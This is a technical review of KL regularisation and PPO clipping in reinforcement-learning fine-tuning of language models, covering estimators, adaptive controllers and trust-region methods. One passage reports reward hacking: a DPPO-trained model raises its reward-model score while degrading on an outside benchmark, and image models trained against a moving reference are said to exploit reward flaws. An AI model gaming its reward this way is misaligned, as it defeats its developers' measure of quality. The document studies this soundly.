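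They also ran asynchronous training, in which responses come from a copy of the model that is several updates old. All four configurations are biased in that setting. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, at asynchrony levels of 5, 10 and 20 with β = 0.005. Training was stable with k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss, and unstable with the other two configurations or with no penalty. Qwen2.5-7B showed the same pattern on MATH at asynchrony level 10, and k1 in the reward beat k3 in the loss on every evaluation.

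With stale responses, the gradient of k1 in the loss no longer averages to zero. It lowers the probability of the model's recent responses and does nothing to hold the model near the base model.

Other results qualify the advice to put k1 in the reward. Yao and colleagues' runs with the penalty in the reward collapsed, but they normalised the penalised reward within each group, unlike the on-policy runs on MATH. Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, argue that long reasoning tasks need a token-level penalty in the loss, even though the whole-response version matches the stated objective. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer questions with a search engine. A method with a whole-response penalty averaged 10.6% accuracy over seven datasets, and ordinary GRPO averaged 31.2%. This compares complete methods, so it is weak evidence about the penalty alone.

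Zhang and Ba also replaced the sampled estimate with a nearly exact sum over the most likely tokens. With this sum, penalising the forward KL gave 42.3% and penalising the reverse KL gave 36.4%. The gap closed when they added a term to keep the output varied. Penalising the forward KL can therefore work well, but we should no longer expect training to lead to the tilted policy.

### The policy GRPO settles on

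In *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, Vojnovic and Yun (2025) study what the k3 penalty produces instead. They look for stationary policies. A policy is stationary if it maximises GRPO's objective when it is also the sampling policy. They ignore clipping and treat each response as a single choice.

Let A(y) be the expected group-relative advantage of response y, and Ā its mean under the policy. Moving a little probability to y raises the expected advantage in proportion to A(y) and lowers the forward-KL penalty in proportion to βπ0(y)/π(y). At a stationary policy, the sum of these two effects must be equal for every response with positive probability, or moving probability between responses would still help. Averaging the sum over π shows that it equals Ā + β. Rearranging gives

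π(y|x) = π0(y|x) / (1 − (A(y) − Ā)/β)

An exact reverse-KL penalty would give π0(y|x) exp(A(y)/β)/Z. The two reweightings compare as follows, with the exponential set to 1 at the mean advantage rather than normalised by Z:

| (A(y) − Ā)/β | Exponential factor | Factor with k3 in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.00005 | 0.09 |
| −2 | 0.14 | 0.33 |
| −1 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 2 |
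| 0.9 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 2.7 | 100 |
| 1 or more | 2.7 or more | impossible |

Bad responses keep far more of their probability under k3. No response can have an advantage β or more above the mean, so the policy has to shift towards good responses until the best one's advantage is less than β above the mean.

The log-ratio is no longer linear in the advantage, so a single temperature can't describe this policy when rewards take many values. Differentiating the formula shows that the local coefficient for a response y is β × π0(y)/π(y). It is β/10 for a response that has become ten times as likely, and 10β for one that has become a tenth as likely.

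With only two possible answers, some temperature always fits, and it is possible to calculate how far it is from β. For groups of two responses, Vojnovic and Yun find that a better answer with probability q under the base model ends up with probability

p = ½ [ 1 − β + √((1 − β)² + 4βq) ]

The exponential form would multiply the odds by e^(1/β). For q = 1%, the results are:

| Nominal β | Share with exponential tilt | Share with k3 in the loss | Coefficient at which the exponential gives the k3 share |
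|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 10% | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 6.9% | 51% | 0.22 |
| 0.2 | 60% | 80% | 0.17 |
| 0.1 | 99.6% | 90% | 0.15 |
| 0.04 | nearly 100% | 96% | 0.13 |

The effective coefficient here is lower than nominal β when β is large and higher when β is small, so a 25-fold range of nominal β corresponds to only about a threefold range of effective coefficients. The mapping also depends on the prompt. For q = 20%, a nominal β of 0.04 corresponds to an effective coefficient of 0.21.

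The gap is widest for outputs the base model almost never produces. If an answer has a base probability of one in a million and β = 0.1, the exponential tilt raises it to about 2%, but under the k3 penalty it can reach 90%. The reverse KL of that policy is about 12 nats, while the forward KL, which the penalty actually limits, is only 2.3. Vojnovic and Yun prove that in this setting the better answer's probability is at least 1 − β for any nonzero base probability. At β = 0.04, which they give as the default in Hugging Face's TRL training library, that lower bound is 96%. With large groups it is 1/(1 + β²), or 99.8% at the same β.

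These are predictions about where training would end, and Vojnovic and Yun ran no experiments. GRPO code also applies k3 to each token rather than to the whole response. If we ignore length averaging, the same reciprocal formula holds for each token's probability given the text before it, with A as the expected advantage of continuing from that token. Over a long response, these per-token factors multiply, and none of them includes the penalty on later tokens.

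### Corrected penalties

Several groups have proposed ways to repair k3. Yao and colleagues describe an option in the verl training library, k3+, that reports the value of k3 but uses the gradient of k2. Zhang and Ba multiply k3 by π divided by a frozen copy of π and name the result k3++. The ratio equals 1, so the value doesn't change, but its derivative is ∇log π. By the product rule, the gradient of k3++ is

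[ (e^(−ℓ) − 1 + ℓ) + (1 − e^(−ℓ)) ] ∇log π = ℓ ∇log π

The exponentials cancel, so k2, k3+ and k3++ give the same gradient on every sampled token when training is on-policy. The choice between them then affects only the logged value.

Vojnovic and Yun propose multiplying k3 by π/π_old, where π_old is the sampling policy, and show that this restores the exponential form. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) introduces a large production model trained with a correction of this kind. According to the reading notes *Read on DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), DeepSeek made the correction because k3's gradients become unbounded when the policy gives a token much less probability than the reference model does. The upper rows of the first table show this growth.

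The factor π/π_old also corrects for stale samples by giving each token the weight it would have if the current policy had generated it. GRPO's original loss applies this weight to the reward term but not to the penalty. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives the weighting that each kind of KL penalty needs when the samples come from an older policy. Token-level weights correct only the token-level gradient. Shah and colleagues note that correcting the whole-response KL would require the probability ratio of the entire response, which varies too much on long responses to be practical.

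The choice of estimator matters more when the estimator is applied to whole responses. Ou, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective*, trained models that fill in masked tokens rather than writing from left to right, so they had to use one log-ratio per response. For a response whose log-ratio is −20, k3 contains the term e^20, which is about 485 million. On Sudoku puzzles, training stagnated at a low reward with k3 in the loss, fluctuated and then collapsed with k1, and improved steadily to the highest reward with k2.

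All of these repairs except Ou and colleagues' omit the KL penalty on later tokens. Yao and colleagues include it by waiting until after group normalisation, then subtracting β times the sum of the current and later log-ratios from each token's advantage. On-policy, this gives the full reverse-KL gradient and leaves the penalty unnormalised, so the fixed point in Mroueh's recursion applies again.

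They tested the method on Qwen3 models, measuring how often at least one of 16 attempts was correct. The 30-billion-parameter model scored 45% on the AIME 2025 competition problems with the method and 22% with an ordinary loss-side penalty, and it drifted less from the reference policy with the method. The 4-billion-parameter model did better on the same problems with the loss-side penalty, scoring 51% against 42%.

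## Controllers that adjust the coefficient during training

In some runs, a controller like the one Ziegler and colleagues used adjusts β during training to keep the KL near a chosen target. The final β can be a good estimate of β_eff, but only under conditions that many runs don't meet.

### The controller of Ziegler and colleagues

At each update, the controller compares the measured KL from the base model with the target:

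e_t = clip( (KL_t − KL_target) / KL_target, −0.2, 0.2 )

β_{t+1} = β_t (1 + K_β e_t), with K_β = 0.1

The first line gives the relative error. With a target of 6 nats, a KL of 6.6 gives an error of 0.1. Clipping limits the error to 0.2 in either direction, so a KL of 12 nats has the same effect as one of 7.2. The second line multiplies β by 1 plus a tenth of the error, so a KL of 6.6 raises β by 1%. The paper's name for this is a log-space proportional controller, because the change in log β is very nearly proportional to the error.

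β can therefore change by at most 2% per update. A tenfold change takes about 115 updates, since log 10 / log 1.02 ≈ 116 and a tenfold fall takes 114. The paper's style-continuation runs used 2 million continuations in batches of 1,024, or about 1,950 updates, which left plenty of time for β to move.

β falls at the start of every such run. The policy begins as a copy of the base model, so the KL is zero and the error is at its lower limit. β then drops by 2% per update until the KL reaches 80% of the target, even if its starting value was good.

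The code that OpenAI released replaces the gain of 0.1 with n/H, where n is the number of responses in the batch and H is a setting called the horizon:

β ← β × ( 1 + clip(KL/KL_target − 1, −0.2, 0.2) × n/H )

In a 2023 blog post on that code, Huang and colleagues list an initial β of 0.15, a target of 6 nats and a horizon of 10,000 for the style tasks. With 1,024 responses per batch, n/H is 0.102, which matches the gain in the paper.

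When a controller has a horizon H, β can change by a factor of at most about e^(0.2N/H) over N responses, regardless of how many updates those responses are divided into. According to Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* documentation for TRL 0.11.4, adaptive control was on by default, with a horizon of 10,000 and a batch size of 128. With those defaults, β could change by at most 0.26% per update, so a tenfold change took at least about 900 updates. In a run of 20,000 responses, β could change by at most a factor of 1.5, so a run that short was practically a fixed-coefficient run even with the controller on.

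The gain can also differ between a paper and its code. *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022) reports a gain that is generally 0.2, which lets the coefficient change by up to 4% per update, but the accompanying library, RL4LMs, hardcodes 0.1 in its controller.

### PPO's own adaptive penalty

PPO had an adaptive KL coefficient before anyone applied it to language models. In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) proposed a KL penalty as an alternative to clipping. It penalizes the KL from the sampling policy, whereas the penalty in language-model fine-tuning usually applies to the KL from a fixed reference model. After each policy update, the algorithm measures this KL. It halves the coefficient β if the KL is below the target divided by 1.5, and doubles β if the KL is above 1.5 times the target.

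"Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms" adapts the KL coefficient β during training because a single value rarely works across problems, or even throughout one problem. On seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1, the best adaptive setting scored 0.74 and the best fixed coefficient scored 0.72. The best clipping setting scored 0.82, and clipping became the standard version of PPO.

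Each update replaces the sampling policy, so this penalty limits how fast the policy moves but not how far it moves in total. If each small update reached its own penalised optimum, it would tilt the previous policy by about 1/β, and the tilts would add up. A hundred updates at β = 10 would give a total λ of about 10. The final β in such a log therefore can't be used by itself to estimate β_eff.

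The two controllers are easy to confuse. OpenAI's measures the KL between the newest policy and the initial one, as described in PyTorch's *AdaptiveKLController* documentation, but Huang and colleagues' blog post describes it as measuring the KL from the previous policy. That can't be right, because the same post reports a KL of about 0.0004 between consecutive policies early in training, and a controller with a target of 6 nats for that quantity would lower β for the whole run.

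The meaning of `target_kl` differs between libraries. In the old TRL, it was a threshold for stopping the optimisation of a batch early (default 1), and the controller's target was called `target` (default 6). In verl's *Config Explanation*, `target_kl` is the controller's target.

### β as the price of a nat

A controller that holds the KL at K is solving a constrained problem: maximise the mean reward subject to KL(π || π0) ≤ K. The usual method adds a multiplier to the objective,

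E_π[r] − β ( KL(π || π0) − K )

and adjusts β until the constraint holds exactly. Here β is a Lagrange multiplier, the amount of extra reward that the best policy could earn if the limit rose by one nat. *KLip-PPO* (2026) describes PPO's adaptive penalty in the same terms, as a "dual gradient step", meaning a step that improves the multiplier rather than the policy.

The multiplier equals 1/λ. For tilted policies, the mean reward is A′(λ) and the KL is λA′(λ) − A(λ), with A = log Z as before. A small increase dλ raises the reward by A″(λ)dλ and the KL by λA″(λ)dλ. The slope of reward against KL is the ratio of the two:

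d(reward) / d(KL) = 1/λ = β

This is the slope of the curve of best attainable rewards, which joins the end points of fully trained runs with different targets. A single run's path through its checkpoints may have a different slope.

For a Gaussian reward with σ = 1, the KL is λ²/2, so a target of 6 nats requires λ = √12 ≈ 3.46, and β should settle near 1/λ ≈ 0.29. The reward gain is also 3.46. Raising the target from 5 to 7 nats would raise the best gain from 3.16 to 3.74, or 0.29 per nat, which matches β. With Ziegler and colleagues' other target, 10 nats, β would settle at 0.22.

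With many prompts, the controller holds only the average KL at the target, because all prompts share one β. Suppose σ is 0.5 on half the prompts and 1.5 on the rest. An average KL of 6 nats then requires λ = 3.1, or β = 0.32, and the KL is 1.2 nats on the first half and 10.8 nats on the second.

A controller also compensates for the scale of the reward, so doubling every reward makes β settle at twice the value and leaves the final policy the same. The logged β is in the units of the reward that reached the optimiser, so it still needs the corrections for reward scaling and length averaging. It also can't be interpreted as a slope if the penalty's gradient is that of a different divergence.

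### Reading β from a log

The log has to contain β or enough information to compute it. Hugging Face's current *PPO Trainer* documentation defines `objective/non_score_reward` as β times the KL summed over tokens, so dividing it by `objective/kl` gives β. The metric `policy/approxkl_avg` is not useful here because it is the KL between consecutive policies.

The final β equals β_eff if the policy has settled at the target KL and earns nearly the best reward possible at that KL. A log of KL and β can provide evidence for the first condition, but it can't establish the second, because the controller holds the KL at 6 nats regardless of how much reward the policy gains. In the Gaussian example, a logged β of 0.29 would misdescribe a policy that has moved 6 nats but gained only 2.5 units of reward, because a tilted policy with β = 0.4 has the same mean reward at a KL of only 3.1 nats.

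Stopping too early can produce a much larger error, even with the KL exactly on target. Suppose that β starts at 0.15 and the KL rises steadily by 0.08 nats per update:

| Update | KL from base (nats) | β in the log | 1/β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.15 | 6.7 |
| 30 | 2.4 | 0.082 | 12 |
| 60 | 4.8 | 0.045 | 22 |
| 75 | 6.0 | 0.038 | 26 |
| After settling | 6.0 | 0.29 | 3.5 |

At update 75, the logged KL is 6 nats and the logged β suggests λ = 26. The policy hasn't had time to respond to a penalty this weak. If training continued, the KL would overshoot, and β would need about 100 updates at its maximum rate of increase to return to 0.29. So β is a reliable guide to the effective KL strength only if the KL has stayed at the target for some time and β has been flat over the same period.

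Noise in the KL estimate matters when batches are small. In the Gaussian example, the log-ratios of individual responses have a standard deviation of λσ, or 3.5 nats. Averaging over 1,024 responses gives a standard error of 0.11 nats, which has little effect on the controller. With 8 responses, the standard error is 1.2 nats, or 20% of the target, and the clip is often active. With still more noise, the controller reacts only to whether each estimate is above or below 6, so the KL settles where half of the estimates exceed the target. The true mean can then be well above 6 nats if a few responses have very large log-ratios. The noise also makes β fluctuate between updates, so its average over the flat final stretch is a better estimate than its last value.

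If the KL saturates below the controller's target, β no longer indicates the effective KL strength. For example, with a 0/1 reward and prompts that the base model solves 20% of the time, the tilted policy can never be more than 1.6 nats from the base model. If the controller's target is 6 nats and the policy stays near the optimum, β falls by 2% per update throughout the run. After 1,950 updates, an initial β of 0.15 would be about 10⁻¹⁸, which reflects only the length of the run. In practice, the KL might still reach 6 nats through changes unrelated to reward, and β would then stop falling at a value unrelated to the tilt.

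Many controllers also put upper and lower limits on β. While β stays at either limit, it acts as a fixed coefficient and the target KL no longer has any effect.

### The initial value and the average

Papers often report the initial β because it is in the configuration. In a long training run, it has almost no influence on the outcome, and Schulman and colleagues say the same of their controller. In the example above, using the initial β of 0.15 would give λ = 6.7, nearly twice the true value.

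Averaging β over the whole run is not a reliable way to estimate λ. The optimum depends on the current coefficient, and a policy that has settled is unaffected by earlier ones. Suppose β in the example rose from 0.038 to 0.29 as fast as the controller allows and stayed there until update 200. Its average over the run would be about 0.125, which would give λ = 8 for a policy whose λ is 3.5. Further training would change the average but not the policy. If the policy never settled, earlier coefficients do matter, but their influence depends on the learning rate and on how the policy was changing at the time, so there is no reason to weight them equally.

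### Controllers in 2025 and 2026

Most current training libraries use a fixed coefficient by default. In his lecture, Lambert says that recipes that keep the KL penalty have returned to small fixed values. Hugging Face deleted the adaptive controller when it rewrote TRL's PPO trainer, which now uses a fixed β of 0.05. TRL's GRPO trainer defaults to β = 0, according to the *TRL documentation*. Lambert also reports that the recipes for GLM-5 and Kimi K3, two large Chinese models, have no KL penalty, so a controller would have nothing to adjust.

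The horizon version is still available as an option. verl offers it with a horizon of 10,000 and a target of 0.1, but its default is a fixed coefficient, and the controller applies only to a penalty inside the reward. A verl run with the penalty in the loss can therefore have a target and a horizon in its configuration that have no effect. verl's documentation page gives the default coefficient as 0.001 in the text but uses 0.005 in its sample configuration. The target of 0.1 is probably a per-token average, since it would be very strict for a whole response. A per-token average of 0.1 allows 50 nats over 500 tokens. AgentScope's *trinity.algorithm.kl_fn.kl_fn module* also has adaptation off by default, and OpenRLHF's *Common CLI Options* still lists a target and a horizon for PPO.

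A few recent papers on online reinforcement learning have returned to adaptive coefficients. *PowerGenie* (2026), which trains a model to design power-converter circuits, multiplies β by exp(α(KL − KL_target)) at each update, within fixed limits. Unlike Ziegler and colleagues' rule, this formula doesn't clip the error, so a large overshoot can raise β sharply in one step.

*Pixelis* (2026), on visual reasoning, uses a PID controller, which responds to the current error, the accumulated error and the latest change in the error. The controller's target is a KL of 0.15 nats per token, or 150 nats over a 1,000-token response, and β is kept between 0.001 and 100. When the accumulated error is at its limit, that term alone changes β by 25% per update, so β can change tenfold in about ten updates. The paper says PID control settles faster and overshoots less than proportional control. If so, the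 final β would be easier to interpret.

Other adaptive schemes don't produce an estimate of β_eff. *Beyond Importance Sampling* (2026) keeps PPO's doubling and halving rule, so its β again refers to the distance from the sampling policy. *GuirlVG* (2025), which trains a model to locate items on a screen, multiplies β by the reward divided by its maximum possible value. The coefficient therefore ranges from zero for a response with no reward to the full β for a perfect one, and it doesn't depend on measured KL. This rule gave a 1.8% improvement over the best fixed β in 500-step runs.

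## What PPO clipping limits and what it leaves free

In a run with no KL penalty, clipping is often the main explicit limit on how the policy changes. Because the limit is relative to the sampling policy, the clip width affects how fast the policy drifts from the base model but sets no maximum distance.

### The clipped objective

For each sampled token, let ρ be its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the sampling policy π_old:

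ρ = π(y_t | x, y_<t) / π_old(y_t | x, y_<t)

If A is the token's advantage, PPO maximises the average of

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1−ε, 1+ε) · A )

The clip function replaces a ratio outside the interval with the nearer end of the interval. The clip width ε is usually about 0.2.

When A is positive, the expression equals A × min(ρ, 1.2). It increases until the token's probability has risen by 20%, then stays flat with zero gradient. When A is negative, it equals A × max(ρ, 0.8), and the gradient is zero once the probability has fallen by 20%.

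| Advantage | ρ below 0.8 | ρ from 0.8 to 1.2 | ρ above 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Pushes probability up | Pushes probability up | No gradient |
| Negative | No gradient | Pushes probability down | Pushes probability down |

Clipping never blocks an update that moves a token's probability back towards its value under the sampling policy. If a token has a positive advantage but its probability has halved, it still gets the full upward gradient. In the bottom right cell, the gradient grows in proportion to ρ and can become very large. Some code therefore adds "dual clipping", which removes the gradient in that cell once ρ passes a second limit. *Adaptive Decoding Methods for Token-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets this limit at 3.

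*DCPO* (2025) notes that a token with a sampling probability above 1/1.2, or about 0.83, can never reach the upper limit of 1.2 on the probability ratio, because its new probability would have to exceed 1.

### Why ratios still leave the interval

Clipping acts only after a ratio has passed the limit, and a single gradient step can carry the ratio well past it. Updates to other tokens can then move the ratio further, because all tokens share the same network. Clipping does not push the ratio back, as Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL*.

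On the first gradient step after sampling, every ratio is 1, so clipping does not change the step. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues conclude from this in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (2020) that the policy can move arbitrarily far, depending on how the optimiser steps. In a run with one gradient step per batch, changing ε from 0.2 to 0.01 would make no difference.

Many language-model runs take several steps per batch by splitting it into minibatches and using each one once. Before a token is used, only steps on other responses can change its ratio. If those steps have already moved the ratio past the limit, clipping can cancel the token's update. Otherwise the update goes ahead at full strength, and the token isn't used again, so clipping doesn't limit how far that update moves the ratio.

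### No budget relative to the base model

Suppose clipping did hold every ratio between 0.8 and 1.2. At each position in a response, let half the probability belong to tokens that rise to the upper limit and half to tokens that fall to the lower one. The KL from the sampling policy at that position is then

0.6 log 1.2 + 0.4 log 0.8 ≈ 0.02 nats

which is about ε²/2. Over 500 tokens, this adds up to 10 nats in one round, as much as the higher of Ziegler and colleagues' two targets for a whole run. The new policy then becomes the sampling policy, every ratio returns to 1, and the next round can add more. A token with a base probability of one in a million could reach 87% after 75 rounds without its ratio ever exceeding 1.2. A penalty relative to the reference policy would grow as these changes accumulated, but clipping has no record of them.

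Real rounds usually move the policy much less. Huang and colleagues reported an average KL of about 0.0004 nats per token between consecutive policies, which comes to only 0.2 nats over 500 tokens.

The KL can, however, exceed 0.02 nats per token. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou et al., 2026) gives the example of a token whose probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80. Its ratio is 0.81, which is inside the interval, but the KL at that position is at least 0.43 nats because the alternatives to that token have together become 20 times as likely. The sampling policy produced those alternatives only 1% of the time, so the batch contains few of the ratios that would reveal the change.

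### Clip width, gradient steps and asymmetric clipping

If a token's probability rises to the clipping limit every round, it doubles in about four rounds at ε = 0.2 and about seven at ε = 0.1. The KL per round grows with the square of ε, so halving ε cuts it to about a quarter if most tokens reach their limits, which is more likely when each batch gets many gradient steps. With few steps, the learning rate has more influence on the speed of drift.

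Heavy clipping can also move the policy away from the tilted form, in which the log-ratio is linear in reward. For example, if two tokens have advantages of 1 and 3 but both stop at a ratio of 1.2, they gain the same log-ratio in that round.

*DAPO* (2025) introduced separate lower and upper limits, 1 − ε_low and 1 + ε_high, and its recipe also has no KL penalty. Common values are ε_low = 0.2 and ε_high = 0.28. The higher upper limit is meant to help rare tokens. With ε_high = 0.2, a token with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2% in a round, while one at 90% can rise to 100%. Rare tokens then become more likely only slowly, and the output may lose its variety, which researchers call entropy collapse. Setting ε_low and ε_high equal also favours decreases. If both are 0.2, a token that rises to the upper limit in one round and falls to the lower limit in the next ends up at 1.2 × 0.8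 = 0.96 times its original probability. With ε_high = 0.28, it ends up at 1.02 times.

According to *DLER* (2025), the tokens that most often hit the upper limit include many transitional words that matter for reasoning. Raising the limit reduced entropy collapse in a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model.

Qi and colleagues got a more complicated result with a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. They removed one or both limits for tokens with a sampling probability below 10%:

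| Limits removed for rare tokens | Result |
|---|---|
| Upper only | Entropy stayed high, but learning was not much faster |
| Lower only | Fast early learning, then a decline as entropy collapsed |
| Both | Fast and stable learning |

Here the lower limit was the one holding back learning, but *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) cautions that the same bound may affect models of different sizes differently.

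### Experiments on whether clipping holds the KL down

Engstrom and colleagues trained simulated robots to move and compared PPO with Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), an older method that explicitly limits the KL of each update. On a humanoid robot, PPO's largest ratios consistently exceeded 1 + ε, but the mean KL between successive policies stayed low compared with TRPO's limit of 0.07 nats.

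Clipping alone probably doesn't explain the low KL. With the extra features of the standard PPO code, such as reward scaling and learning-rate annealing, the KL peaked halfway through training and then fell. With clipping but without those features, it kept rising. The researchers also removed clipping and retuned the other settings:

| Task | Mean reward with clipping | Mean reward without clipping |
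|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 806 | 831 |
| Hopper | 2,513 | 2,371 |
| Walker | 3,292 | 2,867 |

The best policy learning rates without clipping were 5 to 7.5 times lower than those of standard PPO, which suggests that smaller steps can have much of the same effect as clipping. The policies were small networks trained with ten passes over every batch.

Most training systems for language models use one program, the inference engine, to generate responses and another, the training engine, to compute gradients. Small numerical differences lead the two engines to assign different probabilities to the same token, even with identical weights. The denominator of ρ can be either the probability the inference engine recorded or one the training engine recomputes with the old weights. With the recorded probability, ratios are not exactly 1 even on the first step.

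Qi and colleagues tested the effect of this choice on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, using 1,460 maths problems that it could already solve at least some of the time, so a stable method should approach 100% accuracy. Each batch had 512 responses and four gradient steps. Two methods with no clipping or masking of gradients collapsed as the gap between the engines' probabilities grew, and so did a method with PPO-style clipping relative to the recomputed probabilities. Clipping relative to those probabilities therefore didn't keep the model close to the policy that had generated the data.

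A very small share of updates caused most of the damage. In one of the methods that had collapsed, the researchers blocked updates only for tokens with a negative advantage whose probability had already fallen by at least 0.5. This blocked at most 0.5% of updates but made training stable. With a looser threshold of 0.8, training still collapsed.

In larger runs on Qwen3 models with 8 and 30 billion parameters, Qi and colleagues used GRPO with asymmetric clipping relative to the recorded probabilities. This method was more stable than an unclipped one in one setting but collapsed in another. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises tracking approximate KL during PPO because clipping doesn't rule out destructive changes. The distances in all these experiments are between the current policy and a recent one, so they provide no evidence that clipping keeps a model near its base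 model.

### Masking by divergence instead of ratio

Qi and colleagues propose Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO) as an alternative to clipping. DPPO is based on total variation, the amount of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into another. At a given position, the total variation between the current and sampling policies is half the average of |ρ − 1| over tokens drawn from the sampling policy. PPO in effect estimates this average from a single token.

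DPPO removes a token's gradient if its ratio has already moved in the favoured direction and an estimate of the divergence exceeds a threshold δ. The simplest estimate is the change in the sampled token's probability, |π − π_old|, with δ set to 0.15 or 0.2. Another version estimates the KL and uses a threshold of 0.05 nats. Estimates that track the 20 most likely tokens performed about the same.

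Yao, Zhou and colleagues show that the simplest version is equivalent to PPO clipping with a width of δ/π_old in place of ε. The table compares the probabilities at which each method stops pushing:

| Sampling probability | PPO, ε = 0.2 | DPPO, δ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.00008 and 0.00012 | no lower limit; 0.2001 |
| 0.01 | 0.008 and 0.012 | no lower limit; 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.3 and 0.7 |
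| 0.99 | 0.792; no upper limit | 0.79; no upper limit |

Since no probability exceeds 1, DPPO at δ = 0.2 is never stricter than PPO at ε = 0.2. It would allow the fall from 0.99 to 0.80, a change of 0.19, although a δ of 0.15 or the KL version would block it. DPPO differs from PPO mainly in letting rare tokens move further. A token's probability can rise from 0.0001 to 0.2 in one round before the mask applies, which adds about 1.3 nats of KL at that position. DPPO's threshold is therefore an even weaker guide to the achieved KL than PPO's clip width.

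DPPO learned faster and reached higher final scores than GRPO in all five of the larger settings. A version of DPPO that measured divergence from the recomputed probabilities instead of the recorded ones collapsed.

In a separate run, Qi and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model against a reward model. After 450 steps, the reward was 70 with DPPO and 45 with GRPO. But DPPO checkpoints after step 150 did worse on AlpacaEval, an outside test of response quality, even as their reward rose. Qi and colleagues call this reward hacking. Keeping each update close to the sampling policy did not prevent the over-optimisation that Ziegler and colleagues wanted their KL penalty to limit.

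Like PPO, DPPO doesn't pull a token's probability back once it has passed the limit. Yao, Zhou and colleagues replace DPPO's mask with a penalty on the squared change in probability, so the gradient shrinks to zero as the token approaches the limit and reverses beyond it. This limit is also measured from the sampling policy.

### GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5

Lambert explains in his lecture that recent recipes for training agents concentrate on the sampling policy because drift from it is the usual cause of training failure in these runs. Agents work through long tasks with many tool calls, and their responses often come from outdated copies of the model or from an inference engine whose probabilities differ from the training engine's.

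*GLM-5* (2026) describes two schemes. For reasoning tasks, the developers dropped a token if the two engines' probabilities for it, computed with the same weights, differed by more than a factor of 2. They also kept PPO clipping, with widths of 0.2 and 0.28, but measured the ratios against recomputed probabilities. The paper reports that this training was entirely on-policy. If that means one gradient step per batch, every ratio was 1 and the clip widths in the configuration had no effect.

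GLM-5 was trained asynchronously on agent tasks, so the model could change several times while generating a single response. The developers computed the ratio of each token's probability under the current policy to its probability recorded during generation, and removed the gradient of every token whose ratio fell outside a fixed interval. They also discarded responses begun by too old a version of the model.

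The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes training with a similar mask. Neither mask depends on the sign of the advantage, so both also block updates that would bring a token back into the interval.

Kimi K2.5's objective also subtracts τ times the squared log-ratio between the current and sampling policies. This term is 2τ times the k2 estimate, with the sampling policy in place of the reference policy, so near the sampling policy it acts as a token-level KL penalty with coefficient 2τ. Like the coefficient of PPO's original adaptive penalty, τ can't be used as β to estimate the distance from the base model.

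## How far a run with little or no KL penalty moves

The formula λ = 1/β gives the tilt a run would reach if training went on indefinitely. When β = 0, that tilt is infinite, but every real run ends with a finite one. A run with a very small β usually stops long before it reaches 1/β, and its tilt depends on how many steps it took and how large they were.

### Tilt after a finite amount of training

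Take one prompt, and suppose that the policy stores a separate log-probability for every response. Let h be a response's log-ratio to the base model, so that its reward after the KL penalty is r − βh. An idealised update of size η adds η times this penalised reward to the response's log-probability and then renormalises:

h ← h + η(r − βh) + constant

The constant is the same for every response. Since training starts at h = 0, the first update gives h = ηr plus a constant, which is a tilted policy with λ = η. Later updates keep h linear in r and change only the slope:

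λ ← λ + η(1 − βλ)

The reward increases the tilt at a constant rate, while the penalty shrinks it at rate β. If s is the sum of all the step sizes so far and each step is small, this becomes dλ/ds = 1 − βλ, and the solution is

λ = (1 − exp(−βs)) / β

When s is several times larger than 1/β, the exponential is close to zero and λ is close to 1/β. When s is much smaller than 1/β, λ is close to s, whatever β is. For example, with β = 0.001 and s = 5, λ is about 5, even though 1/β is 1,000.

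| β | λ at s = 5 | λ at s = 50 | λ at s = 500 | Limit, 1/β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 50 | 500 | none |
| 0.001 | 5.0 | 49 | 393 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 4.9 | 39 | 99 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 3.9 | 9.9 | 10 | 10 |

Early in training, the penalty lowers λ by a fraction of about βs/2. At β = 0.001, s would have to reach about 200 before the penalty lowered λ by 10%. With a Gaussian reward of standard deviation 1, the policy would by then be more than 16,000 nats from the base model, so for such a reward a coefficient of 0.001 is practically the same as zero.

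In this idealised setting, an unpenalised run that stops at s has the same policy as a fully converged run with β = 1/s. Its β_eff is therefore 1/s, and early stopping limits the KL in the same way a penalty does.

The log-odds between two responses grow as s times the difference in their rewards. The post *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation* points out that under PPO, the better of two options therefore gains log-odds without limit, even when its reward is only slightly higher. At s = 5, though, a reward difference of 0.1 multiplies the odds by only 1.6. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* shows that with weak regularisation, the optimum tends to concentrate on one high-reward region. This applies to a trained model only if the run got near the optimum.

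### Replacing the reference during training

Some recipes periodically replace the reference policy with the current model. The penalty drops to zero at that moment, and the next stage can tilt the new reference as far as the first stage tilted the original. If every stage reaches its optimum, the tilts add up, as they do with PPO's original adaptive penalty. After K stages,

π_K(y|x) ∝ π0(y|x) exp(K r(x, y)/β)

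so the tilt relative to the original model is K/β. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation*, derive this result to explain why image models trained against a moving reference tend to exploit flaws in their reward.

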